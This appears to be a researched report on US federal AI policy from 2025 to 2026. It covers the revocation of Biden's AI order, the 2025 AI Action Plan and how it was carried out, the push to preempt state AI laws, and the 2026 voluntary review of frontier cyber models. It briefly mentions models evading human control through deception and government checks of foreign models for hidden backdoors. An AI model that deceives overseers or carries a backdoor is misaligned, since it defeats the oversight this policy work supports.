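# The Second Trump Administration's Science Advisory Council and the 2025 AI Action Plan

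## What was revoked in January 2025 and what survived

In January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) and called for a new national plan. The White House published that plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan), on July 23. It put competition with China and deregulation ahead of safety rules. Trump also re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST, or the council) that January. The council advises the president but cannot make rules, and the job of writing the Action Plan went to officials elsewhere in the White House.

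How big a change this was depends on what the Biden order had done, and on how much of it a revocation could reach.

### Executive orders and the offices behind them

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president can use one to make a department write a report, convene a committee, draft a rule or change how it buys software, but not to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, or to impose a duty on a private company unless Congress has already granted that power in a statute. Biden's and Trump's AI orders end with the same clauses, under which agencies act only as far as law and appropriations allow and nobody gains a right to enforce the order in court.

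A later president can revoke an executive order in a single line. This ends the order's instructions, but statutes, appropriated money and documents that agencies have already issued stay in place until someone deals with them separately.

Several White House offices share responsibility for AI policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates federal AI research under a 2020 statute and led the work on the Action Plan, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing paper, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The Senate confirmed its director, Michael Kratsios, in March 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs how agencies spend, buy and regulate. The National Security Council, run by the national security adviser, covers military and intelligence questions. Trump also added a Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The council Biden had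 set up to coordinate AI policy, which had a chair and 28 named officials, included no equivalent post.

### What the Biden order did

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and only a few of them directly concern AI companies.

The main one is section 4.2, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that are good, or could easily become good, at seriously dangerous tasks. The order's examples are helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Until Commerce set its own technical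 conditions, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the machines at one site could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

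A company above the threshold had to report its training plans, who held the finished model and how they guarded it, and the results of its "red-team" tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Section 4.2 did not require any particular test result or let Commerce withhold approval or stop a release.

Biden demanded all this under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era statute that lets the president compel information from companies to assess whether American industry can supply the national defense. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security argued in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would come to rely on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could tamper with them. The choice of statute drew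 criticism, including in a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, which contrasts the order's worries about algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs with the defense law that Biden used for section 4.2.

In practice, the duty amounted to one mandatory survey, which the bureau sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposed rule, published that September, would have required quarterly reports instead, each covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. The law firm Akin's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, shows that the bureau kept the 10^26 threshold for models but counted only clusters with faster internal networks than Biden's interim test had required. Hodan Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of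 Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI policy.

In a separate provision, Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models. He relied on emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks for this provision and notified Congress in *House Document 118-75*.

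Nearly everything else in the order assigned tasks to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of Commerce, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing. OMB had 150 days to tell agencies how to manage their own AI, including by appointing a chief AI officer in each and applying minimum safeguards wherever AI affects people's rights or safety. The Labor Department had to publish best practices for employers and study how the government could support workers displaced by AI. The Justice Department had to coordinate the enforcement of existing civil rights law in cases involving AI, and the housing department had to explain how that law applies to tenant-screening software.

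### The reversal

Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term. Holland & Knight's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), another law firm's summary, counts 78 orders and actions revoked together. In the text of the revocation, which the Federal Register (2025) printed a week later, the AI order is item (ggg), between an order about COVID-19 vaccination and one about sanctions over the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programs, the border and climate policy, not AI. Two other Biden orders on the list, one on racial equity and one on policing, also mattered for AI because parts of the AI order's civil rights section relied on them.

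Executive Order 14179, on AI, followed on January 23, 2025. Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). Trump assigned an action plan to the White House science adviser, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto and the national security adviser, but not to PCAST, and gave them 180 days, until July 22, to submit it.

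The same three officials had to immediately review everything agencies had done under the Biden order. If they found an action that was, or might be, an obstacle to the new policy, the agency responsible had to suspend, revise or rescind it "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", and grant whatever exemptions it could in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

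The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) credits the January 23 order with revoking Biden's order, but Trump had already revoked it on January 20. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) notes that the repeal nullified Biden's order but left the agency actions under it in place. Trump also asked for a review of such actions on January 20, but the review did not by itself cancel any of them. Whether each measure survived therefore depended mostly on the authority behind it.

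### What ended

The reporting duty for AI developers ended. The Defense Production Act is still law, and Commerce's general authority to survey industry under it comes from an older order that Trump left in place. But only the Biden order told Commerce to use that authority on AI developers, continuously and above a set threshold, so the quarterly reporting rule lost the directive it was meant to carry out. A later president could issue the same instruction. In June 2026, Trump brought back a form of federal review for advanced models, which Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported was voluntary.

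Revoking the order also ended Biden's coordinating council, which the order had created, and the instruction to work toward mandatory AI guidelines for critical infrastructure such as power and water.

The labor and civil rights assignments ended, but the Fair Housing Act, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the federal wage laws still apply to decisions made with AI, because Congress passed them and no order can repeal them. Agencies were no longer instructed to explain those laws, coordinate their enforcement and report back. This changed nobody's legal rights, but it is a real loss for anyone who thinks discrimination by software goes unnoticed unless someone is assigned to look for it.

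Biden's instruction to propose rules on foreign customers of cloud services lapsed, but it rested partly on an order Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. That order was not on the list of 78.

### What OMB rewrote

OMB could not simply drop its guidance on agencies' own use of AI, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires it to issue a memorandum on the subject. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 also requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and OMB to oversee the terms of AI contracts. Both statutes cover independent regulatory agencies, which Biden's definition of "agency" had excluded.

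OMB issued the replacements on April 3, 2025, ten days late. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), rescinded and replaced the Biden-era memorandum on AI use. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (AGORA) did the same for the memorandum on purchasing.

Many of the earlier requirements survived. Each agency must have a chief AI officer, and most must publish an AI inventory every year. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before deployment and prepare an impact assessment, which an uninvolved reviewer inside the agency examines. They must then monitor the AI, maintain human oversight and, where appropriate, give the people affected a way to appeal. An agency must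 stop using a system that does not comply unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver and the agency publishes a summary of the reasons.

According to Brookings, OMB merged two sensitive categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", into one, dropped election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent from the examples, and moved the compliance deadline from December 2024 to April 2026. Brookings adds that agencies should now favor American-made AI, and that vendors may not train commercial products on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent, a stricter rule than Biden's.

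Vought also departed from the Biden order itself in two other ways. Biden had asked for the public to be told when AI was in use, but Vought's minimum practices include no general duty to do so. Biden had also wanted agencies to assess "disparate impacts", cases where a system leaves one group worse off whether or not anyone intended it. Vought refers instead to "unlawful discrimination", which gives agencies more room to decide what counts.

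The White House described the memoranda as a break, writing in a fact sheet that they "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". The Benton Institute republished the fact sheet as *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*. In the announcement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on needless bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules. Brookings found the continuity more striking than the change, and the memoranda's actual requirements support that view. The shift is mostly in emphasis, as officials now have a standing instruction to speed up adoption, and the safeguards come after it. Brookings also cautions that, under both administrations, a memorandum governs agencies, and its terms bind a contractor only once they are in procurement regulations or in the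 contract. The purchasing memorandum was still in use in May 2026, when the OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026) described it as guidance to federal agencies.

### What continued

Some measures that people associate with the Biden order never depended on it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI, comes from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and Biden's order only told agencies to build on it. The order does not mention the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, which also survived and was renamed in June 2025.

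The National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives researchers and teachers access to computing power and data, was more closely tied to Biden's revoked order, which gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch it. But the idea came from the 2020 statute, and by January 2025 the foundation had been running the pilot for about a year. The Republican-controlled House Science Committee called it successful, and the foundation announced a permanent operations center for it after the Action Plan came out.

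Much of the rest survived because of the order's age. Most of its one-off tasks had deadlines of a year or less, which had passed by January 2025. Revoking an order does not withdraw the reports or guidelines it commissioned, though an agency can withdraw them itself.

### How heavy the regime was

By January 2025, developers of the largest AI models had answered a compulsory survey under the Biden order and faced a proposal for quarterly reporting, but they needed no license and had no federal test to pass. The White House's claim that the order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" is hard to defend as a description of what companies faced at that time. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* classes the order as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector, and the order's 36-page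 text supports that classification.

The administration has a stronger case about where the order was heading, because a company reading it could reasonably have expected binding requirements within a few years. Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to work NIST's framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. Within 240 days of that, the national security adviser and OMB were to coordinate steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof", through regulation or otherwise. If Homeland Security kept to its timetable, the second deadline fell around December 23, 2024, four weeks before the revocation. Biden also asked for recommendations on regulating the training and release of models that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and for a strategy on regulating AI in drug development. The order repeatedly encouraged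 independent regulators to consider rules of their own.

Still, none of these passages gave an agency any new legal power. To act on one, an agency would have needed authority under an existing statute and then had to finish a rule, and agencies had a poor record of doing so. The reporting rule, which would only have required companies to provide information, was still a draft more than a year after Biden signed the order. Much of what Trump revoked was instructions that might have led to regulation of AI companies. The binding requirements already in force applied mainly to federal agencies, and OMB reissued most of those in April.

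## What the Action Plan told agencies to do, and what they did

The January 2025 AI order set a deadline for a new plan and left its contents open. Early in 2025, OSTP and the National Science Foundation asked the public what the plan should contain. More than 10,000 people and organizations replied, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). OSTP led the drafting, and three officials signed the plan: Kratsios; David Sacks, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

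CSET found many of the respondents' ideas in the 23-page plan, including faster building permits, support for open models (which anyone can download and modify) and pressure on states to regulate less. CSET suggests this may be why early reactions were mostly favorable. Google and many others had also stressed immigration as a source of AI talent, but the plan does not mention it. Its energy proposals also omit solar and wind power.

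The Action Plan lists its tasks as "Recommended Policy Actions". It is not a statute, a regulation or an executive order, so an agency needs separate legal authority to carry them out. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes the document as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector, the same label AGORA gives the Biden order. Still, presidential appointees have good reason to treat a White House recommendation as an instruction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wrote in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the plan "requires" it to review its old cases.

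### Three pillars and three executive orders

The plan has three parts, called pillars. The first and longest, on innovation, covers deregulation, open models, research, worker training and the government's own use of AI. The second, on infrastructure, covers data centers, chip factories and the electricity to run them. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from rivals.

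Trump signed three executive orders to go with the plan, and these do bind agencies. One directs them to offer federal land for data centers and to speed up permits, partly through FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates approvals for large construction projects. By August 27, 2026, two data-center projects had entered FAST-41, and the Energy Department had selected four federal sites for a first round of development, according to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington policy institute. The department had started looking for sites in April 2025, three months before the plan came out.

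Another order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program promoting "full-stack" exports, in which American companies sell chips, models, software and applications abroad as one package. Commerce launched the program in October 2025 and received 78 applications. By late August 2026 the department had not publicly named any priority packages, and the Wilson Center found no public financing commitment tied to one.

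The remaining order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, deals with what the government buys, and belongs with the plan's deregulatory proposals.

### The search for rules to remove

The plan's first pillar begins with deregulation. OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, then work with the relevant agencies on the responses. OMB was to review every agency's rules and revise or repeal any that "unnecessarily" hinder the development or use of AI. The review was also to cover guidance documents, policy statements, memoranda and agreements between agencies, which are usually easier to withdraw than regulations.

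OSTP published its request in September 2025. The Wilson Center counts that as the start of the promised review but names no binding federal rule on AI that an agency repealed as a result. Its auditors may have missed a repeal, since they could not verify about a third of the plan's recommendations from public sources. But there was also little to repeal, because Biden's reporting rule for AI developers never got past the proposal stage and the rules that most often bind AI companies are general laws on subjects such as fraud, credit and housing.

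The plan called for a review of every investigation the FTC had opened under Biden, and of all its final orders and settlements, to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025, the commission canceled its settlement with Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action* calls this the first FTC action to implement the plan.

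In 2024 the FTC had accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people with fake product reviews, and the company settled by accepting a ban on selling any service that generates reviews. In canceling the ban, the FTC said the law holds a supplier responsible for a customer's deception when the supplier writes the deceptive material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to deceive. The 2024 complaint described users who generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published a false one or that Rytr knew of any such use. The commission concluded that Rytr had broken no law and that the settlement therefore burdened innovation without protecting anyone.

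The change of commissioners probably mattered more to the Rytr decision than the plan did. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had made the same argument in a dissent in September 2024, ten months before the plan was published. The commission also wrote that it would keep pursuing companies that use AI to deceive consumers, so the decision does not exempt AI companies in general.

The Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. CSET points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. In August 2026 the framework's website still listed the revision as in progress. Because the framework is voluntary, the edits will not change any company's legal duties.

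The purchasing rule could have more effect. The plan proposed that the government buy large language models (the kind behind chatbots) only from developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump's order on "woke AI" made this an instruction to agencies. Developers can still sell any model to other customers.

A free-market objection to this part of the plan is that it removes rules but adds government discretion. Officials have to decide whether a chatbot is objective, whether a state's laws are too burdensome, and which companies' export packages deserve federal support. A company can read a regulation in advance and challenge it in court. It has much less protection against an official's opinion of its product, and a strong incentive to keep that official happy. If federal sales stay separate from the rest of a developer's business,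 a good reply is that every customer sets terms, and a developer who dislikes the government's can sell elsewhere. But if the developer trains one model for all its customers, the government's terms may also shape what the others get.

### The safety work in the plan

The plan also calls for a fair amount of safety research and testing, mainly for national security reasons. It says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to trust in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. It therefore told the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, to lead a program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make a model fail. It also told agencies to organize a hackathon in which academics would look for vulnerabilities in AI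 systems.

The plan assigned testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal center that had been called the AI Safety Institute until the month before. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The reasoning was that adversaries' models may later be able to do whatever the best American models can do today. CAISI was to work "in partnership" with developers, and the plan did not propose mandatory testing. The plan also asked CAISI to check foreign models for hidden backdoors and Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

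This is one of the areas where agencies have produced the most results. By August 2026 the testing center had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It had also published a preliminary assessment, with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the cyber capabilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center could not tell from public sources how other agencies use these findings.

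Agencies have produced less on biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and the plan proposed an enforced requirement that every institution receiving federal research money use a supplier that does so. It also directed OSTP to set up a way for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers. The Wilson Center found neither the requirement nor the warning system in place. In August 2026, the protection in force was still the Biden administration's 2024 screening framework, which applies to federally funded life-science research.

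### State laws

The administration has pushed hardest on state law, although the plan itself has no legal force. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm Multistate.ai cited by S&P Global. Several large companies had complained in the public consultation about having to follow a "patchwork" of state rules.

The direct remedy is an act of Congress that preempts, or overrides, state law. Republicans had tried that first with a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted it down in July 2025, about three weeks before the plan came out.

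The Action Plan tied federal AI funding to states' AI rules. Agencies with discretionary funding for AI were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. Under the plan, however, the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan gave no test for telling a prudent law from a burdensome one.

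Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* recounts that the administration then failed a second time to get preemption into a bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which goes well beyond the plan. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. Commerce was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and withhold, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" (quoted in a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute), certain broadband grants from states that have them. The order also directed the FTC to explain how federal consumer law applies when a state requires companies to alter an AI model's "truthful outputs".

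Much of this fell behind schedule. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but Commerce missed the March 11 deadline for the list of onerous laws. It still had not released the list when the law firm Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), after the Justice Department's first court intervention in late April. The order's broadband conditions apply to money that states have left over for other uses from a $42 billion program to connect homes and businesses to the internet. Commerce was expected to publish the conditions in March. By late September it had issued neither the conditions nor its general guidance on the leftover money, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). As a result, up to $21 billion was on hold for states whether or not they regulate AI, and senators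 from both parties were asking for its release.

The December order named only one state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, an antidiscrimination law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, 2026. The department's civil rights chief, Harmeet Dhillon, said that laws requiring companies to put "woke DEI ideology" into their products are illegal, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that both sides, including Colorado's attorney general, had jointly asked to suspend the deadlines in the case.

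Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14, so the court never had to rule on the administration's legal theory. The new law relies mostly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado legislators had amended the original act before, so the lawsuit may not be the only reason they replaced it. But the administration did get a weaker law in the one state it had singled out.

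The FTC put forward another theory on July 1, when it announced a proposed policy statement (FTC, 2026) under which a company may be deceiving consumers if it secretly distorts its model's answers for ideological ends. The FTC argued that if a state law forces a company to do that, the company cannot obey both state and federal law, so the state law has to give way. Its example was Colorado's AI Act, which Polis had replaced seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

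EPIC's director, Alan Butler, has made a similar point about the December order, arguing that a president cannot eliminate state laws. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override some state AI laws and leave states in charge of matters such as child protection, zoning and their own purchasing. That request lends Butler some support, because the administration would have little need for a statute if an executive order could override state laws.

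Congress has moved slowly, and lately away from what the White House wanted. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte's press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), announced a narrower bill on July 23, with three sponsors from each party. It would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws. The House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed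 no further action as of September.

Trahan has since gone further, calling in a summary published on November 19 for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones standing. That would give companies a national minimum but not the single set of national rules that many of them asked for in 2025. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). At the end of November 2026, Congress had still not enacted a preemption statute and no court had ruled on the administration's theories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

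### The first-year record

The White House announced that the plan contained over 90 federal policy actions, and the trade publication GovCIO repeats that figure in *One Year Later*. The Wilson Center counts 103 recommendations. The counts most likely differ because many of the plan's bullet points contain more than one task, and each count divides them differently. The bullet point on the FTC, for example, includes a review of investigations and a separate review of final orders. Counting a task once for each agency involved would produce an even higher total.

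The Wilson Center judged that by August 27, 2026, the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. It found work in progress on nine and could not verify the other 33 from public sources. Some of those 33 may be finished, especially where the work is classified. "Completed" means only that an agency has produced the public document, program or other administrative output that the plan called for.

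CSET also runs a tracker, last updated on November 6, 2025, that sorts the plan's provisions by responsible office, supporting offices and type of action (CSET, 2025). It is much more useful for finding out who was supposed to do something than for checking whether they did it.

Agencies made the most progress where they could act alone. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, launched a platform in August 2025 that lets agencies try AI models for free. The military's equivalent had more than 1.5 million users by June 2026. The Labor Department announced about $50 million in retraining grants, and the National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories. The foundation's research computing program, which began under Biden, has supported more than 600 research teams. The plan also proposed a financial market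 in computing power, so that startups and academics could buy it without long contracts, but the government has not created one.

Agencies made much less progress on the parts of the plan that required construction. The Energy Department offered about $1.9 billion to upgrade transmission lines, and federal regulators ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers. The Wilson Center found no completed data center, no added megawatts and no measurable cut in permitting times that it could attribute to the plan. It blames the general difficulty of building infrastructure in the United States more than the administration. A year is also a short time to build a power line. Much of the remaining work depends on money from Congress or on agreements with companies and foreign governments.

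## The argument for speed, its critics and the federal checks of 2026

The Action Plan's priorities rest on an argument about competition with China, which officials have made in the plan itself and in speeches and statements around it. Its premises are roughly these:

- The country that leads in AI will gain decisive economic and military power.
- China is close enough behind the United States to overtake it.
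- The country with the largest AI "ecosystem", meaning its chips, models and software and the businesses that depend on them, will set standards for the rest of the world.
- Early regulation slows the leader down.

The conclusion is that the government should clear obstacles out of developers' way and hold back on new rules.

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) makes the claim about ecosystems and also compares AI to the space race. Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Sacks as saying that the country must win the AI race "to remain the leading economic and military power".

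Vice President JD Vance argued against early rules at an AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, five months before the plan. He said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). He added that not all safety concerns "go out the window", a caveat that Hodges (2025) quotes with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

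Commentators often call people who hold this view "accelerationists". Some technologists use the word for themselves, but in Washington it mostly refers to officials who want AI to advance quickly with few restrictions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, uses it that way in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, whose full title includes the claim that accelerationists "still rule the roost". The label loosely covers both people who think the risks of AI are exaggerated and people who take them seriously but worry more about China.

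### Objections and replies

When the plan came out, The Hill found that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. Most of the objections concern the conclusions drawn from this.

One criticism is that the race has no clear finish. The space race ended, for most purposes, when Americans landed on the Moon. A country with the best AI models this year has to build better ones next year, so a government could use the race to postpone safety rules indefinitely. Some observers preferred to compare it to an arms race, which fits better, but the United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limit theirs. Supporters of the plan can reply that a temporary lead is still worth having because, for example, a few months' head start in finding software flaws gives defenders time to fix them. That is a good reason to want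 the lead, but it does not show that any particular safety rule would eliminate it.

Critics also argue that haste makes accidents and misuse more likely, because companies racing to release first have less time to test. Supporters of speed usually reply that it would be worse if a less careful rival were ahead. This reply is stronger for misuse than for accidents, because American defenders benefit from studying a dangerous capability before an enemy has it, but being ahead does not protect anyone from a malfunction in an American model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), cites recent OpenAI incidents that compromised the technology company Hugging Face and institutions around the world.

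Another objection is that talk of a race serves large companies. Axios (2025) described the plan as a green light for industry to move as fast as it wants. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects praise from the chip designer Arm, the software company Box and the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for chief executives. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the plan's export program could approve deals companies would have made anyway. An argument can benefit a company and still be correct, however. Regulation can also protect large companies, since they can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a startup cannot.

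Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, welcomed the plan's safety testing and research in July 2025 but criticized the administration's decision that month to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 AI chip to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. These sales are hard to reconcile with the plan's call to keep advanced chips away from rivals. Defenders of the sales argue that Chinese developers who buy American chips stay within the American ecosystem and buy less from Chinese chipmakers. That is consistent with the argument about standards, but the same chips help Chinese developers build better models, which matters a great deal if China is close behind.

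The premise that early rules slow the leader is also uncertain. The plan itself, in AGORA's copy, attributes slow adoption in fields such as health care partly to distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If that is right, some rules would speed up the use of AI. CSIS similarly argues that AI companies' high valuations depend on mass adoption by a skeptical public. It also writes that Americans overwhelmingly want federal regulation, even if it somewhat hinders innovation. But it gives no percentages or question wording, and poll answers about speed and safety can depend heavily on how the pollster describes the trade-off.

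### Mythos and the June order

The administration became much more worried about advanced models in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic said a user could direct the model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected partners. OpenAI soon released a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to a select group of companies and agencies.

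CSIS reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Technology companies and other White House officials objected.

Trump was due to sign a milder order on May 21, with technology executives attending, but the White House pulled it at the last minute. That draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

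*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who see it next. The 30 days end with the release to those partners, so the public release may come considerably later. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

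Everything in the order was voluntary for companies, but agencies had to strengthen the government's own computer systems and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out the weaknesses of voluntary review: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find a problem.

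CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, because the main developers had already agreed to let the federal testing center examine their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported.

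Others expected more pressure on companies. A commentary in Lawfare, a legal publication, argued that the government could compel companies to participate without formal licensing by buying only from those that did. Just Security argued that a licensing requirement would need a statute and that courts would quickly block one imposed without it.

### Export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone.

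This was compulsion, and the June order's disclaimer did not prevent it. Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorizes, and Commerce's power over exports comes from elsewhere. The argument that licensing would need a new statute is also weaker here, because the department was using a power it already had, although it had never before used that power against a publicly available AI model.

On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it was doing so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

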